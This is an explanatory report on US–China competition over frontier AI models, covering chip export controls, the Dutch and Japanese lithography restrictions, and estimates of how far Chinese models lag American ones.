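# US–China competition over frontier AI models in 2023, the allied chip restrictions and China's AI governance response

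## What does a frontier model need, and who controlled the inputs in 2023?

The United States and China are competing to build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In 2023 American companies held the lead, and Chinese companies released dozens of rival models. The US government was trying to keep the most powerful AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China, and during the year the Netherlands and Japan joined its restrictions on the machines. China issued the first binding national rules on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Much of the competition was over one physical input, the specialised chips on which developers train their models.

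### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. In 2023 that mostly meant large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, gives the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard as examples. It requires a frontier model to "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so the threshold rises as models improve. The definition excludes systems built for narrow tasks, however good they are. *UK Department of Science, Innovation & Technology publishes papers on frontier AI* (2023), a summary by the law firm Wiggin, gives chess as an example of a narrow task.

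*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) instead defines a frontier model as a highly capable model that could plausibly have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The paper acknowledges that a binding law would need a much more precise definition, and that its authors don't have one they are confident in. The capability definition is more practical for comparing countries because it only requires ranking models.

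Developers train a language model in two stages. During pre-training, which takes the vast majority of the computing power, the model predicts each next word in millions or billions of documents. Its predictions are random at first and improve as training corrects its errors. During fine-tuning, the developers train it further on smaller, carefully chosen datasets so that it performs particular tasks and behaves as they intend.

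A frontier model needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, which the field calls compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Because it is a total rather than a speed, a developer with slower chips can in principle reach the same figure by using more of them or running them for longer.

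### Why compute matters so much

Researchers have found that a model's error at predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and training compute grow. These regularities, called scaling laws, let a company estimate roughly how much a larger training run will improve average performance before paying for it. Nobody can reliably predict which particular skills the larger model will have. Some skills seem to appear suddenly, though researchers dispute whether the jumps are real or result from scoring answers as simply right or wrong.

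*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training compute of notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold over thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. Over two years, then, compute rose about sixteenfold while a dollar bought perhaps twice as much, so developers had to spend about eight times as much. The UK government put the development cost of the most capable models in 2023 at tens of millions of pounds, and expected it to reach hundreds of millions or even billions soon.

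According to research that the UK government cites, better algorithms roughly halved the compute needed for a given performance each year. A developer short of chips can therefore recover part of the gap by improving its algorithms, which depends more on talent than on hardware. The inventors of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as was available before. Fine-tuning, better prompts and tools such as web browsers also improve a finished model at a small fraction of the original training cost.

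Running finished models for users, called inference, takes more compute than training them. Amazon's cloud business estimated that inference made up 90% of its workload. A chip shortage therefore limits how many people a company can serve as well as how large a model it can train.

Of the four inputs, compute is the easiest for a government to withhold. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. By contrast, two users cannot run their work on the same computing power at the same time, officials can count chips and measure their performance, and a cluster of tens of thousands of chips draws enough electricity to be hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues make these points to argue for governing AI through compute, but they acknowledge that training compute is only a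 rough proxy for what a model can do, and that some specialised models could be dangerous while using little of it.

### Who makes the chips

Frontier models use chips descended from graphics processors (GPUs), which turned out to suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia, an American company, designs these chips but does not manufacture them. It had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, according to figures collected by Sastry and colleagues. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactured the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90% of the market for making other companies' chips at the 10-nanometre level and below, and Samsung of South Korea had the rest. These nanometre figures, or "nodes", label generations of manufacturing technology. A smaller number means a more advanced process, but it no longer measures any feature on the chip.

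TSMC in turn depends on machines that it cannot build. The most critical are lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines for the most advanced method, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Japanese companies compete with ASML in the older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV), which is still widely used. The Netherlands and Japan together had more than 99% of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Chip factories also need equipment for depositing thin layers of material, etching them and checking the result. American companies are the dominant or only suppliers of several kinds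 of this equipment, and nearly every Chinese chip factory relied on American machines.

CSIS estimated that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's most advanced lithography company, was more than fifteen years behind Dutch and Japanese firms in the kinds of chips its DUV machines could produce.

More recent figures suggest that a few suppliers still dominate the supply chain. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a single-author preprint, measures concentration at each layer with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four firms with equal shares score 2,500.

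| Layer of the supply chain | Index in Akimitsu's preprint |
| --- | --- |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 |
| Gallium production | about 9,800 |
| Advanced packaging (joining processor and memory in one unit) | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 |

US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800, and models are the least concentrated layer here. Some bottlenecks are outside American and allied control. For example, gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, comes almost entirely from China. Akimitsu points out that each of these inputs is a small part of the final product's cost, so even a steep price rise matters little to buyers compared with losing the supply altogether.

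Most AI developers rent chips from cloud companies instead of owning them. Three American firms (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominate that market outside China.

### How an export control works

An export control is a government rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a licence to do so. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS chairs a process that also includes the Departments of Defense, State and Energy (Congressional Research Service, 2022).

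A seller first checks the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of controlled items. If the entry for its product requires a licence for the destination, the seller has to apply for one, and officials judge the application under a stated policy. In a case-by-case review, they weigh factors such as the customer and the level of technology. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse by default, which CSIS describes as a ban in practice.

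The Entity List restricts exports by customer, naming companies, universities and other bodies. American officials must have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a listed body is involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A seller then needs a licence to send that body goods it could otherwise ship freely. A committee of the same departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides who is on the list. It can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

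The most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so neither instrument would achieve much if it covered only goods leaving the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US law to some products made entirely abroad. It can apply if the product, or essential equipment in the factory that made it, is the direct product of certain American technology or software. For the rule to apply, the seller must also know that the product is bound for a restricted destination, use or customer, depending on the version of the rule. So a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with American equipment may need a US licence before it goes to China, even if it has never been in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* traces the version for companies on the Entity List to August 2020.

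US export controls have a wide reach in practice. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over shipments to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, as the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). Between 2020 and 2024, Bosch had sent Huawei and its affiliates about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and automotive software without the required licences. The sensors had a broad range of consumer uses, and none of the products was hardware used to train frontier models.

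### The rule of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined these instruments in its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips (above thresholds that BIS later revised), computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips. It also required "US persons", broadly American citizens, residents and companies, to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. BIS said it wanted to keep advanced computing out of nuclear weapons design, missile development and military decision-making, and it also cited mass surveillance as a human-rights concern. But the chip controls applied to China as a whole. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" had made military and civilian uses hard to tell apart, so a company training a chatbot faced the same licence requirement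 as a weapons laboratory. US officials had briefed close allies, according to the bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), but no other government adopted matching controls at the time. CSIS calls acting alone a gamble, because Dutch and Japanese firms could have moved into the market that American firms were leaving.

### The companies and the regulators

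Three American developers mattered most. OpenAI made ChatGPT and GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT's paid version. Google made the Bard chatbot and owned the research laboratory DeepMind. Anthropic, a younger company, made Claude. Google owned its computing infrastructure, while OpenAI and Anthropic relied on partnerships with the large cloud companies.

Four of the main Chinese developers were established internet businesses:

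- Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and makes the Ernie models.
- Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models.
- Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and makes the Hunyuan models.
- ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot.

The other two were start-ups. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in 2019. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, in 2023. The October 2022 rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, which included the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek but none of the six. The controls affected the six mainly by limiting which chips they could buy.

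The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's lead regulator of online content and generative AI. In 2023 it issued the Interim Measures, a set of rules on generative AI, together with other bodies including the Ministry of Science and Technology, which is responsible for research policy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the technology industry. A standards committee called TC260 turns the rules into tests that companies can apply to their models.

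### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2023

- **7 October 2022:** The Bureau of Industry and Security announces the new controls, and those on chipmaking equipment take effect.
- **12 October 2022:** The restrictions on US persons take effect.
- **21 October 2022:** The controls on advanced chips and supercomputers take effect.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **December 2022:** The US Commerce Department adds SMEE to the Entity List.
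- **Late January 2023:** The United States reaches an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking equipment.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- **16 March 2023:** Baidu presents its chatbot, Ernie Bot.
- **July 2023:** The CAC and other Chinese bodies issue the Interim Measures.
- **23 July 2023:** Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment take effect.
- **1 August 2023:** China's export controls on gallium and germanium take effect.
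- **15 August 2023:** The Interim Measures take effect.
- **1 September 2023:** The Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment take effect.
- **17 October 2023:** The Bureau of Industry and Security releases two rules that update the 2022 controls.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- **1–2 November 2023:** The United Kingdom hosts the AI Safety Summit.
- **6 December 2023:** Google announces its Gemini models.

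## How far behind American models were Chinese ones, then and since?

Since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The gap was wider at the start. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no Chinese model matched it until May 2024. Chinese companies claimed parity long before then, and by some measures the two countries were again almost level in 2026. The measured gap depends a good deal on what a test covers and how the researcher counts the months.

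### The releases of 2023

Baidu was the first large Chinese company to present a rival to ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Robin Li, introduced Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. He showed recorded demonstrations instead of a live one, and Baidu's shares fell by as much as 10% in Hong Kong that day. Most people could not try the chatbot until 31 August, when Baidu opened it to the public after getting regulatory approval.

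Others followed within weeks. SenseTime, best known for facial recognition, presented SenseChat on 10 April, and Alibaba presented Tongyi Qianwen, the first of its Qwen models, the next day. The speech-recognition company iFlytek launched Spark on 6 May, and its chairman promised that by 24 October it would beat ChatGPT in Chinese and equal it in English. Zhipu and the start-up Baichuan released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Zhipu's ChatGLM2-6B and Baichuan's 7B model came out in June, and Baichuan followed with a 13B model in July and a second generation in September. The number in such names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

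01.AI, the start-up of former Google China head Kai-Fu Lee, released Yi-34B in November. DeepSeek released its first models the same month, starting with a family of coding models and following on 29 November with a general-purpose model, DeepSeek LLM 67B.

Chinese media called the rush the "war of a hundred models". The brokerage CLSA counted about 130 Chinese large language models by July, and Li put the figure at 238 by October. Many of these were small or adapted an existing open model to a single industry, so the total is a poor measure of how advanced the best Chinese models were. In November Li complained that building so many separate foundation models wasted resources, though he had a commercial interest in saying so because Baidu wanted other companies to build on Ernie.

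The table gives Epoch AI's scores and compute estimates for some of the open-weight models, with two American ones for comparison. A higher score means a more capable model.

| Model | Developer | Release | Score | Training compute (10²² FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 125.8 | 2,100 |
| Baichuan-7B | Baichuan | June 2023 | 85.6 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | July 2023 | 113.5 | 81 |
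| Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan | September 2023 | 100.2 | 20 |
| Qwen-14B | Alibaba | September 2023 | 111.8 | 25 |
| Yi-34B | 01.AI | November 2023 | 117.3 | 61 |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | DeepSeek | November 2023 | none | 80 |

The best Chinese score rose by more than 30 points in five months. By November, Yi-34B was about level with GPT-3.5 Turbo (116.6), OpenAI's cheaper model, but well short of GPT-4, which had used roughly 34 times as much training compute. The scores are rough enough that the range for Yi-34B (108 to 122) overlaps with the range for GPT-4, which starts at 119. The first Chinese model with a score is Baichuan's from June, so the index doesn't show how good Ernie Bot was in March.

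### Claims of parity

Baidu made the boldest claims. In June 2023 it said that Ernie 3.5 had beaten ChatGPT overall and GPT-4 on several Chinese-language abilities, citing tests by the state-run newspaper *China Science Daily*. In October Li said that Ernie 4.0 was in no way inferior to GPT-4. iFlytek said on 24 October that Spark had met its chairman's target.

Baidu based its June claim partly on C-Eval, a set of 13,948 multiple-choice questions in Chinese on 52 subjects, from middle-school to professional level. When researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University and the University of Edinburgh introduced it in May 2023, GPT-4 was the only model to average above 60%. By late June, a Zhipu model ranked above GPT-4 on the C-Eval leaderboard. On Epoch's broader measure, no Chinese model matched GPT-4 for almost another year.

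SuperCLUE, a rival Chinese leaderboard, also scored open-ended answers, and GPT-4 generally stayed ahead of the Chinese models on those. SuperCLUE reported in July 2023 that accuracy on multiple-choice questions was not enough to predict which model people would prefer in open-ended use.

Contamination, where a model's training data includes the test questions, can also inflate benchmark scores. Developers gather training text from the web, where exam questions circulate with their answers, so a model can score well from memory. This can happen by accident. In autumn 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence disclosed that a dataset it had used to train its Aquila2-34B model contained all 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems.

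*Skywork* (Wei et al., 2023), a paper from the Chinese company Kunlun, described a way to check whether a model had trained on test questions. The researchers had GPT-4 write new problems in the style of GSM8K, then compared how well each model predicted the text of the new problems and of the real ones. A model that predicts the real test questions much better has probably trained on them.

To prevent contamination, C-Eval took its questions from mock exams in PDF and Word files and kept the test answers private. Developers could still train heavily on similar exam questions, which raises the score without any leak. It isn't clear how much contamination or this kind of training inflated the Chinese results.

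*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, which Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding published in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023, was the best-known case against the parity claims. They judged Chinese language models to be at least two or three years behind the best American ones. They wrote that Chinese developers mostly followed research published abroad and also had to work around chip restrictions and censorship. They were responding to an argument then common in Washington, that regulating American AI companies would hand the lead to China, and they argued that the United States was far enough ahead to regulate.

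Their estimate was fair to the open Chinese models of the time. Baichuan-7B, released that same month, scored below the 7-billion-parameter model Meta had released in February. But the estimate was soon out of date. A Chinese model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo within five months of the article and GPT-4 within a year. The three authors were right that the parity claims were false, but the lead their policy argument relied on shrank to well under two years.

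### Yi-34B and Llama

Yi-34B started a different argument, about whether the leading Chinese models were really Chinese. It topped a leaderboard of open base models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, ahead of the much larger Llama 2 70B. Then Eric Hartford, an independent developer, pointed out on the site that Yi-34B had the same architecture as Meta's Llama, with two components renamed. 01.AI said it had changed the names during its training experiments and agreed to restore Meta's names.

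A model's architecture specifies how many layers it has, what each one computes and how they connect. Its weights are the values learned in training, and producing them accounts for almost all of the cost. 01.AI had used Llama's architecture for Yi-34B but trained its own weights from scratch. This saved engineering time and made Yi-34B work with software already written for Llama, but 01.AI still had to do the training run, which Epoch AI estimates took about three-quarters of the compute that Meta used for Llama 2 70B.

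The dispute came back in February 2024, when *The New York Times* used Yi-34B as an example of China's dependence on American technology. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, replied in a fact check that developers everywhere commonly reused the Llama architecture. I think most engineers would agree that EleutherAI has the stronger argument about Yi-34B itself.

Many of the hundred models did depend on Meta in a wider sense, because they started from its published designs and weights. But Yi-34B scored slightly above Llama 2 70B with half as many parameters, which copying can't explain.

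### How a score becomes a lag in months

The scores above come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. A simple average would not work, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post, explains the method, which comes from the statistics of exam design. Each model gets a capability *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty *D*, the capability at which a model scores 50%, and a slope *a*, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

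1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

If the slope is 0.1, for example, a model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score about 73%. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known results at once. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Researchers can convert a gap in scores into a gap in time by taking the best Chinese score and finding when American models were at that level. Epoch AI, which treats scores within one point of each other as equal, used data to December 2025 and found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The longest lag was the time Chinese models took to match GPT-4.

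American progress comes in jumps, so the Chinese score usually falls between two American models. DeepSeek-R1, which upset stock markets in January 2025, is a good example:

- OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and scores 135.3.
- OpenAI's full o1 came out on 17 December 2024 and scores 142.3.
- DeepSeek-R1 came out on 20 January 2025 and scores 139.3.

The lag was 4.3 months measured from o1-preview, the last American frontier model that R1 had matched, and 1.1 months measured from o1, the first American model to exceed R1's score. Measured from OpenAI's announcement of o1 on 5 December, it was 1.5 months. A straight line between the two American models' scores reaches R1's score in early November, which gives a lag of about two and a half months. The uncertainty ranges for R1's and o1's scores overlap slightly, so R1 may have been even closer.

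Epoch's description of its method, read literally, gives the shorter count, because it measures the lag from the last day on which the leading American model was no better than the Chinese one. But Epoch's minimum of four months rules out a one-month lag, so its published range seems to follow the longer count. Comparing two estimates of the gap requires first checking which count each one uses, since that choice can affect the result more than the models do.

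### The gap in 2026

At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones, and found that the open models lagged by four months on average. The two comparisons overlap heavily because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

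That test was lenient. The researchers recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these runs. When they instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

In June Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 and placed it roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Opus 4.7 had come out in April, so the lag would be about two months at most. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found in its own evaluation that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the lag about six months. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months that June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety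 debate* (2026).

 $

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. The blogger scaling01 used partial benchmark results to calculate a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, which places K3 between American models of February and March 2026. By that measure, K3 came 5.3 months after the February model and 4.4 months after the March one. Extrapolating from current trends, scaling01 also estimates that China will match Claude Mythos Preview about nine months after Anthropic announced it in April 2026, with a range of roughly seven to twelve months. These are one blogger's estimates, but the post includes the calculations behind them.

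GLM-5.3 followed in August. Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's September model, according to a late-November Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article also cites a September estimate by Mozilla of a three-to-six-month gap for open-weight models. It suggests that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States tightens access to rented chips and American companies make distillation (training on another model's outputs) harder, but it gives no method for this projection.

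Two other pieces from late 2026 estimate a similar gap. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six to seven. The ChinaTalk piece starts from Epoch's work, so it adds little independent support. Most of the estimates for 2026 fall between four and seven months, and differences in method are large enough to hide any trend within the year.

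### Why other measures show near parity

Other reports from the same year describe Chinese models as almost level with American ones. In a June article on China's advances and the US safety debate, Axios reported that Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, suggested Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3%. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that talk of China catching up has persisted even though evaluations kept finding a lag.

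Part of the disagreement is about units. Stanford's survey uses ratings from a chatbot arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ratings work like those in chess, so only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. If the leading model has 1,400 points and its rival has 1,375, the gap is under 2%, and voters should prefer the leader about 54 times in 100. Neither number measures how many months the rival needs to catch up. Percentage gaps on ordinary tests also mislead, because a model that scores 85 out of 100 is only about 6% below one that scores 90 but makes 50% more mistakes.

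The measures also test different tasks. Arena voters mostly judge answers to everyday requests, on which a weaker model can do as well as a stronger one. Kimi K3 came first in a web-design arena, according to scaling01, but it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. The Intelligence Index from the company Artificial Analysis gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, at which Chinese models are strong. The post puts K3's lag on that index at only 1.2 to 1.6 months.

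Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder on the public ones. If so, Epoch AI's estimate of the gap would be too small. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes buying training data aimed at particular benchmarks as standard practice across the industry, including at American companies, and defends Z.ai's published scores as genuine. It says the model is still likely to be narrower than the best from Anthropic and OpenAI.

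The measured gap also depends on who released a model last. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July but ninth by mid-September, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the index and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In late November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware. New American models account for some of the wider gap, but Artificial Analysis also revised its tests between August and November, so the scores from those two months are not on the same scale.

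All of these comparisons use models available to the public or outside testers. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. ChinaTalk argues that American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush to release theirs. It therefore adds two months to the American lead. This is the author's personal estimate, and it would bring the Chinese lag in late 2026 to eight or nine months.

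## How did the Netherlands and Japan join the chip restrictions, and how did Beijing retaliate?

The American lead in models depended partly on chips that China could not make for itself, and American law alone could not keep China from gaining that ability. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan privately agreed to restrict exports of some chipmaking machines. Both brought rules into force later that year without naming China. The rules largely ended sales of the newest machines to China, but Chinese companies had months to buy them before the rules took effect and could still buy slightly older machines afterwards. Beijing retaliated mostly by acting against American companies and requiring licences for mineral exports, and neither ally withdrew its rules.

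### Why Washington needed allies

The American rule of October 2022 restricted sales of chipmaking machines according to the kind of chip a factory makes. It targeted factories making processors at 16 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, or storage memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more. US officials would by default refuse licences to sell any Chinese-owned company the 11 listed types of machine that only such factories need. Limits on machines that can also make older chips depended on which factory would use them. SMIC, China's biggest chip manufacturer, could still buy them from American suppliers for its 28-nanometre plants but not for its 14-nanometre ones.

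Nobody outside the United States made substitutes for the 11 types of American machine, but Dutch and Japanese companies had the skills to develop them. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the machines on its own, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The foreign companies had seen little point in spending billions of dollars to compete with established American suppliers, but a large Chinese market with no American sellers might have made the spending worthwhile. Their new machines could then have competed with American ones in other countries too.

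ASML and its Japanese rivals, chiefly Nikon, were already ahead in lithography. CSIS infers that Washington wanted its allies to promise that their companies would not supply replacements for American machines and would stop selling advanced lithography machines to China.

The October rule extended American law to some chips made in foreign factories, but not to foreign chipmaking machines, Swanson reported in *The New York Times* (*Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*, 2023). The White House relied on persuasion to restrict those machines. This had worked in 2019, when the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China, according to IO+'s summary of Dutch newspaper reporting, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

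### The understanding of 27 January 2023

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached their agreement on Friday 27 January, after high-level meetings with US national security officials in Washington. President Biden had received the Dutch and Japanese prime ministers at the White House earlier that month. The governments published neither a text nor a list of who took part in the talks, so most of the available information comes from unnamed officials. Some of them told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because some details were still unsettled. CSIS's sources confirmed that the agreement covered advanced lithography and replacements for American machines.

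The secrecy was probably meant to make Chinese retaliation less likely, since Beijing had often used trade restrictions to punish other countries. There was also little to publish yet, because both allies still had to change their regulations. It wasn't clear that they had the same legal powers as the United States.

The allies' aims only partly matched the American ones. In a letter to parliament on 8 March (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023), the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, gave three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons and other unwanted uses, to avoid long-term dependence on other countries, and to preserve the Netherlands' technological leadership. The last aim was also a reason for caution, because ASML funds its research from its sales. Schreinemacher described the choice of machines to restrict as "surgical", intended to disrupt the supply chain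 as little as possible.

China was the largest overseas market for Japanese chipmaking equipment in fiscal 2021, with 33% of sales. A journalist pointed this out to the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, in *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), from METI, the ministry that runs Japan's export controls. Nishimura later said that the new controls would have only a limited effect on Japanese companies' earnings. He also told reporters that Japan had not coordinated them with the American controls, according to the BBC's *US-China chip war*. That is hard to reconcile with the reports from January, but it let Japan present the policy as its own.

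### The two national rules

Countries often agree on export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that keeps common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Every member, including Russia, must approve its decisions. Schreinemacher told parliament that the chance of agreement was small, so the Netherlands acted alone. It used Article 9 of the European Union's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control additional goods for reasons of public security or human rights.

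Japan had a simpler route because its export control law already covered chipmaking equipment in general. METI only had to add machines to the list in an ordinance. Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang (2023), in *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a lawyers' guide to the change, count 33 controlled categories, up from 10. The table follows the two legal texts, and its counts of Japanese items at each step come from the IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*.

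| | Netherlands | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | 8 March 2023 | 31 March 2023 |
| Final text | 30 June 2023 | 23 May 2023 |
| In force | 1 September 2023 | 23 July 2023 |
| Legal form | New ministerial order, under EU and Dutch law on dual-use goods | Amendment to a ministerial ordinance, under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act |
| Lithography | The more advanced DUV immersion machines; EUV machines and protective films for EUV masks | All DUV immersion machines; some equipment and materials for EUV (4 items in all) |
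| Other machines | Three kinds of equipment for depositing or growing thin layers | Deposition (11 items), etching (3), cleaning (3), heat treatment (1), inspection (1) |
| Destinations | All countries outside the EU | All countries |

Neither text names China, but Japan's licensing procedure treats it differently from trusted countries. An exporter with a general licence can ship the listed machines to trusted countries without seeking approval for each shipment. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) counted 42 countries and territories with a simplified procedure, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Exports to China require either a licence for each shipment or a special licence for a customer with which the exporter has a continuing relationship.

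The Dutch rule was much narrower than the Japanese one. The explanatory note to the rule, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), forecast 24 licence applications at the start and 20 a year after that. Only a handful of Dutch companies made the listed equipment, which made up a small part of their sales.

### Where the rules drew the line in lithography

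Both rules use a formula for the smallest feature a lithography machine can print:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the silicon. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but immersion machines raise it to about 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the silicon. These machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, so the formula gives roughly 36 nanometres. For a good "dry" machine, with the same light and an aperture of 0.93, it gives about 52. Both countries set the limit at 45 nanometres, so the restrictions cover the immersion machine but not the dry one.

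The 0.25 in the formula brings the immersion machine under the 45-nanometre limit. The Wassenaar list has the same limit but uses 0.35, which puts the machine at 50 nanometres and leaves it uncontrolled.

The Dutch rule for DUV machines adds a second test that Japan's rule lacks, on how precisely the machine lines up each new pattern with the one beneath it. A machine needs a licence only if its alignment error is 1.50 nanometres or less. Alignment matters because a chip has dozens of layers, and because a factory can print lines finer than its machine's normal limit by exposing the same layer several times, which requires placing each exposure precisely.

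ASML said in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) that the Dutch licence requirement applied only to its NXT:2000i and later immersion machines. Its older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, were not covered. On paper, Japan was therefore stricter about immersion lithography than the Netherlands, although ASML was by far the larger supplier.

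### What Chinese companies could still buy

Chinese chipmakers had been buying equipment as fast as they could even before October 2022, because they expected controls. The allied rules then gave them plenty of notice. Japan took almost four months to go from announcement to enforcement, and the Netherlands took almost six.

Dutch sales continued after 1 September because the government gave ASML licences to ship the newly restricted machines to China until the end of 2023, so that the company could fulfil its contracts. ASML expected almost no licences for Chinese customers from 1 January 2024, according to TMTPost's *ASML*, eleven months after the understanding in Washington. Shortly before the new year, the government withdrew part of a licence for two of the newest models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

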